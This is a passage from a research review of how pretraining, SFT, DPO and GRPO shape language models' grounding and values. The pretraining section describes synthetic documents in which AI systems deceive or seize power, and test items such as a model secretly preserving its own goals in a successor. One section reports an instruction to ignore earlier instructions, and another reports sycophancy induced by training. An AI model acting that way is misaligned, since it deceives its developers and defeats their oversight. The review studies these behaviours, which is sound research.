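The grounding direction leaves 65% of DPO's gain unexplained, and Gupta and Gupta found a second direction, nearly at right angles to it, that also affected grounding. The strength of the starting checkpoint's preference for one answer over the other was a better predictor than the grounding direction of which questions DPO would change.

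### Whether pretraining supplies the mechanism

The starting checkpoint had already been through instruction training, so these experiments can't show that the mechanism came from pretraining. Work by Minder and colleagues suggests it might have. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 models to obey an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it, which the models learned to do with 85–95% accuracy. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. That direction also worked in the base model of the same family.

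Pretraining therefore seems to give a model at least part of what it needs to choose between prompt and memory. That study didn't test Qwen 2.5, and its direction came from a model trained on this specific choice, so the direction may differ from the one in Gupta and Gupta's starting checkpoint.

### Differences in data and budget

The nine recipes differ in training data and training signal as well as algorithm. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs for three epochs, while SFT trained on 1,500 examples for two. DPO's rejected answers were exactly the remembered facts that the test counts as failures, but most of the GRPO recipes had no comparable signal. On HotpotQA, a remembered answer can be as correct as one taken from the passages, so rewarding correctness does little to favor the passages.

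Bi and colleagues compared SFT and DPO more evenly, using the same kind of faithful answers as SFT's targets and DPO's preferred answers. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, SFT raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that followed the passage from 35.8% to 36.9%, while DPO raised it to 69.7%. DPO also trains on rejected answers, and that contrast could explain the gap. But SFT barely changed any of their measures, so the training may also have been too light.

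Preference data can also change which passages a model follows, and an average update rate would not reveal this. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) found that SFT made models favour passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question. DPO undid these preferences in a 1B Llama model but strengthened the preference for similar wording in an 8B one. The two models were trained on different preference data, and in the 8B model's data the preferred answers were more similar to the question than the rejected ones. The models also differed in size, so the data may not be the only cause.

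### A warm start that didn't help GRPO

Poor coverage on the training questions could also explain GRPO's small gains. The starting checkpoint gave the prompt's answer at least once in eight attempts on 97.8% of the test questions, but on only 38.0% of the training questions. In training, 61% of groups gave no learning signal because all their answers earned the same reward.

Gupta and Gupta gave the model a *warm start*, a short SFT stage on 200 examples. This raised the 38.0% figure to 45.3% and the update rate on the conflict test by 2.3 points. The same GRPO recipe then added only 0.1 points (p = 0.91).

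This counts against the explanation that GRPO needed only a few more examples of the right behaviour in its samples. However, the share of groups without a learning signal stayed at about 62%, so the warm start did not remove the main obstacle. A larger increase in coverage, or a reward that distinguishes answers based on the prompt from remembered ones, might still work.

### GRPO with a reward for using evidence

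Other studies found much larger gains when GRPO rewarded the use of evidence directly. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, studied questions about long documents, where a model must find several relevant passages before it can answer. They proved a bound on how strongly a reward for the final answer encourages the model to select a needed passage j:

$$0\leq\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j}\leq p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar{\delta}_j\Pr(E_j)$$

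Here r is the reward, s_j is the adjustable score that determines the probability p_j of selecting the passage, and δ̄_j is the most the passage can add to the reward. E_j is the event that the model has already selected the other passages that make this one useful. If an answer requires four passages and the model selects each with a probability of 20%, the other three are all present only 0.8% of the time, so the learning signal is tiny. A separate reward for each correct passage adds a term that doesn't depend on E_j.

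They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on 46,000 questions with and without the extra reward. On RULER-QA, a test with documents of up to 128,000 tokens, the model scored 75.2% before training, 73.2% after training with the answer reward alone, and 88.9% after training with both rewards. But finding evidence is a different skill from preferring it to memory. In Gupta and Gupta's single run, a reward for citing the right passages raised the update rate by only 0.4 points.

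Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, compared GRPO with DPO, using both to train models for grounding. The models diagnosed heart conditions from patient records, and a separate language model scored how well the records supported their reasoning. The scores below run from −100 (contradicted) to 100 (fully supported).

| Model | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.3 | 62.4 | 77.0 |
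| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4 | 51.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.3 | 68.9 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.5 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 62.5 | 46.2 |

GRPO did better on both Llama models, while DPO did better on two of the three Gemma models. The training signals differed, because GRPO also rewarded correct diagnoses and DPO learned from answers by several models. GRPO without the grounding reward achieved between a quarter and a third of the full gain on the three models tested. The same model supplied both GRPO's reward and these scores. A different grader found smaller improvements.

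*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to reward answers that matched a passage, and some passages were deliberately false. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 80.9%, compared with 72.9% for Bi and colleagues' DPO method and 70.3% for SFT. But accuracy rose at least as much, from 59.3% to 84.9%, on a version of the test with true passages, so most of the gain may come from better reading and answering in general. Gupta and Gupta's update rate avoids this problem because it counts only answers that follow one source or the other.

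A faithful model should also decline to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with one passage that contained the answer and one that did not. A model passed only if it answered correctly from the first passage and declined to answer from the second. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on different combinations of single-step and multi-step questions, always with the same reward. The table gives percentages.

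| Training data | Multi-step pairs passed | Single-step pairs passed | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 30.0 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| Both passages for every question | 61.0 | 75.3 | 36.6 |
| Only multi-step questions answerable | 27.4 | 31.5 | 35.6 |
| Only single-step questions answerable | 0.0 | 14.7 | 35.5 |

When only one kind of question was answerable in training, the model learned to use the kind of question as a shortcut for deciding whether to answer. With only single-step questions answerable, it declined to answer 96% of the multi-step questions even when the passage contained the answer. All three runs used the same method and reward, but their pass rates on multi-step pairs ranged from 0% to 61%, while their MMLU-Pro scores differed by only 1.1 points.

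Training on both passages also helped with conflicts between prompt and memory, although the training questions came from ordinary factual datasets. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 47.0% on passages with false facts, but only from 84.5% to 85.8% on the true versions, so the gain is specific to these conflicts. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3 4B, which went from 36.9% to 40.7% on the false passages.

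## How pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data set a model's values

A model that can answer from either a prompt or memory still tends to favour one. Most models can likewise argue for or against the death penalty, so what matters is which side their answers take when a user asks for a view. In this research, a model's *values* are the positions its answers express on questions that facts alone can't settle. Earlier training stages might limit how far later ones can change these positions, even when the model can express either side.

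### Text about AI in pretraining

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose similar behaviour. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on another 50 billion. The baseline used ordinary text. For the second, they removed most text about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

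The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 article questions, but no synthetic documents were written for the 1,503 textbook questions.

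All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's Instruct data. The table gives misalignment rates in percent before and after these stages. "AI prompt" means the prompt told the model it was an AI assistant, which is close to the wording used before SFT. The last column is the average score after DPO on seven ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Articles, before | Articles, after | Articles, after, AI prompt | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after, AI prompt | Ordinary benchmarks |
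|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 49 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 | 48 |
| Bad behaviour added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 46 |
| Good behaviour added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 45 |

After identical SFT and DPO, the model with added documents about good behaviour still chose the harmful action less often than the baseline on the article questions (13% compared with 35%). Their average scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by only 4 points. They scored 51% and 53% on MMLU, and both scored 62% on IFEval, so a developer would learn little from these tests about how often each model chooses the harmful action.

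The loss of general ability was uneven, though Tice and colleagues call it minimal. The model trained with added documents showing good behaviour scored 11 points below the baseline on both ARC-Easy, a science test, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Its PIQA score of 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The content of the documents probably didn't cause the drop, because the model trained with added documents showing bad behaviour did equally badly on PIQA.

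Later training preserved only part of the effect of pretraining. The researchers also added documents about good or bad behaviour in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The model given documents about good behaviour had a misalignment rate of 0.9%, and the one given documents about bad behaviour had a rate of 73.5%. After SFT and DPO, the rates were 15.2% and 45.7%. When the researchers instead spread the documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining, the model ended up less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but they have no firm explanation.

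The safety examples in SFT and DPO dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Because both stages contained little training on the behaviour being measured, these results don't show that SFT and DPO are unable to remove the remaining differences. The released Olmo 3 7B, which had different pretraining and none of these synthetic documents, scored 15.2%, so adding such documents is not the only way to reach a low rate.

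The baseline's rate is also hard to interpret. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The baseline scored 45% and had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which suggests weak preferences more than bad ones. Choosing by position alone can't explain rates of 9% or 73%. The researchers trained each model only once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance differences between runs.

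*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one as the assistant. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines how the last stretch of pretraining text affects how much of the refusal behaviour taught by SFT survives further training. But SFT and DPO removed most of the differences that pretraining had produced between Tice and colleagues' models on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

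### How SFT changes a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through SFT and preference training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the 50 questions on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

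A *value drift* is the change in one of these averages between two checkpoints. If the share of answers that support immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the drift in support is +15 points.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. With WildChat, the 3B Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, its neutral answers rose by only 1 point and its supportive answers by 15.

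These changes match the datasets. GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions, so some of the neutral values the test measures may be a tendency to refuse.

SFT also seems to matter in a much larger commercial model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. Even when the responsible stage is known, unwanted behaviour can be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety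 Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the SFT examples that show such behaviour often works surprisingly poorly.

### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this training caused little or no value drift. With UltraFeedback, for example, the three methods raised support for abortion by 5 to 11 points. But the conclusion is too strong for some of their results. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, both more than the 15-point change they attribute to SFT on Alpaca.

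They explain the mostly small drifts by the content of the pairs. The *value gap* of a pair is the distance between the stances of its two answers:

$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{(s_w-s_l)^2+(n_w-n_l)^2+(o_w-o_l)^2}$$

Here s, n and o are the probabilities that an answer is supportive, neutral or opposed, and w and l mark the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% and the rejected one has 25%, 65% and 10%, the gap is 0.07. If one answer is certainly supportive and the other certainly opposed, the gap is 1.41, the largest possible.

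In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap, and their answers differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. A preference loss depends on what distinguishes the two answers. If both support immigration and people prefer the clearer one, training teaches the model to write clearly and should do little to change its stance.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had Qwen 2.5 72B write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version always labelled the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always labelled the opposing answer as preferred. The table shows how many percentage points each method moved the 3B Llama model towards the preferred stance after SFT on WildChat.

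| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Death penalty | support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

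DPO overrode the values set by SFT on several topics. A 90-point rise in opposition to abortion means at most 10% of the answers expressed that opposition before DPO and at least 90% did afterwards. SFT had therefore not made the model's position permanent, and the small drifts with ordinary datasets occurred at least partly because the preference pairs had too little contrast.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances that SFT already favoured and only partly shifts the model towards others. This fits the results on immigration, where support rose slightly more than opposition, but not those on abortion or climate action, where DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support.

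The differences between the methods are also hard to attribute to their loss functions, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger drifts. They attribute SimPO's small effect to its margin, because changing the margin made little difference, but they don't report trying a higher learning rate.

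PPO did change values after SFT on Alpaca. When the preference data favored opposing answers, PPO raised opposition by 42 points on climate action and 37 on immigration, compared with 11 and 26 for DPO. However, the paper reports exactly the same drifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong. If either set is right, PPO's failure to change the WildChat model's values isn't a general property of PPO.

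### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Real training data seldom contain only one side of a dispute. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two sides. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping only those where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

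For each pair of groups, they put half of the questions into training, with 25 rewordings of each. They made 11 versions of the data, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) with five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

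The *agreement score* measures which group a model sides with:

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the majority answer of the first and second group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, matching the Democrats on 80, the Republicans on 15 and neither on 5. Its score is 80/95, or 0.84. A score of 0.5 means that it matches both groups equally often.

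*Amplification* is how much further the score is from 0.5 than the training mixture is. If 70% of the training examples had the Democratic answer, a score of 0.84 means the model amplified the imbalance by 14 points. The table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is +25, and a model that always scored 0.5 would get −25.

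| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Lowest and highest result | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

The sequences that ended in GRPO amplified imbalances least. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model learns little from GRPO when its sampled answers agree. If a model gives one option a probability of 95%, all eight sampled answers agree about 66% of the time, and at 99%, about 92% of the time. DPO left the models very confident, which would explain why GRPO had a weaker effect after DPO than directly after SFT.

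Some of the amplification occurs because the test records only the model's most probable option. A model that learned a 70/30 mixture exactly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, and the test would record an agreement score of 1. If a user sampled answers from the same model, 70% would be Democratic, with no amplification.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a score from the full probabilities. Amplification persisted but was smaller, especially after SFT. This check doesn't remove the problem, because the two groups' answers are often similar. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose one of two options, a model that gives that option a 70% probability has the highest possible Democratic score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the sequences may also change with the choice of score.

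When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, agreement scores followed the training mixture closely and the average amplification disappeared. The models still learned a preference from the mixture.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal which opinions a model had learned. Scores on eight of them, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, did not change systematically with the mixture. This is because the benchmarks don't measure opinions, not because scores had reached a ceiling.

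### Which methods reset an earlier preference

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a political preference and then tried to remove it. They used SFT to create 11 Llama models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then varied the mixture in the last stage of each training sequence.

A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture reset every model's preferences. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and strong preferences disappeared only when a clear majority of examples favoured the other party. Sequences with both DPO and GRPO retained even more of the old preferences. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models did not reach equal agreement with the two parties on any mixture. This sequence amplified new imbalances least and kept old preferences most strongly.

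The loss functions explain much of the difference between SFT and DPO. On a question where a share p of the examples has the Democratic answer, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of p, wherever it started. The DPO loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi(R)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where D and R are the Democratic and Republican answers. With a balanced mixture, p is 0.5 and the last term is zero, so the best DPO model is the one that training started from. SFT treats the balanced data as an instruction to give both answers equally often. DPO treats the same data as no reason to favour either answer more than before.

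DPO can therefore override a model's old preference, even though it builds on it. With Liu and colleagues' β of 0.1, the formula implies that a model with a 99% preference for the Democratic answer would become neutral if about 61% of the examples favoured the Republican one. Real training usually stops short of the optimum the formula describes, so it may need a larger majority.

GRPO also gets no signal to change the model from a balanced mixture, since both answers earn the same average reward. Its failure with one-sided data is closer to a real limit because, as with mathematics problems, GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model almost never gives. This limit depends on both the model and the method, since a second round of SFT did change models with the same initial preferences.

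SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high as that of DPO and GRPO, which may explain part of SFT's success. In both this study and *Value Drifts*, the method that changed values most had by far the highest learning rate, so neither experiment gives a clean ranking of the methods.

Models with the same final preference also differed in how easily it changed. Liu and colleagues told models that favoured the Democrats after two stages of training to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. This changed 39% of the Democratic answers from models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 14% from models that had already favoured the Democrats. Earlier training also had some effect after a preference had reversed. Among models trained in three stages, further fine-tuning on Republican answers changed 83% of the Democratic answers from models that had once favoured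 the Republicans, compared with 28% from models that had favoured the Democrats throughout. An agreement score measured only at the end would not show these differences.

### Whether multiple-choice answers measure values

An answer to a survey question may show only that a model has learned which option to pick. Before SFT, all three base models in Liu and colleagues' study chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. These choices didn't reveal any opinions, so the study can't show whether the models had already acquired some in pretraining.

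The results for covered questions are weak evidence of general values, because the models had trained on rewordings of those questions. The new questions are a better test. Agreement scores on them also followed the training mixture, but less closely. They changed little once one side had more than about 70% of the examples. This suggests that the models learned some general preference as well as answers to particular questions.

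The most common answer is also a crude summary of what a group believes. On many questions, Democrats and Republicans gave similar ranges of answers and differed only in which option was slightly more common. A model can give the most common Democratic answer every time without resembling Democratic voters, many of whom chose something else.

Bhatia and colleagues let the models write freely instead of choosing from fixed options, which is closer to how people use them. Their method still measures the stance of a text and can't distinguish a considered neutral view from a refusal. Tice and colleagues asked about actions, but choosing an action from two options differs from taking it. They note that their models lacked the skills for more realistic tests, such as long tasks with tools.

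Values measured in one way may not predict other behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores on three tests of social bias did not consistently change with political or religious agreement. Safety, proactivity and conciseness also varied separately in Janiak and colleagues' comparison of preference methods.

Some evidence suggests that opinion training changes more than survey answers. Liu and colleagues used models with opposite preferences to answer ordinary questions from GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' preferences, although their training data contained no opinion questions. This held when they grouped the results by training sequence, by dataset or by smaller model. Delta-learning pairs similarly made Olmo 3 more sycophantic without openly rewarding sycophancy. A dataset can therefore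 contain a signal about values that a reader would not notice, while pairs of answers about a political topic can contain almost no such signal.
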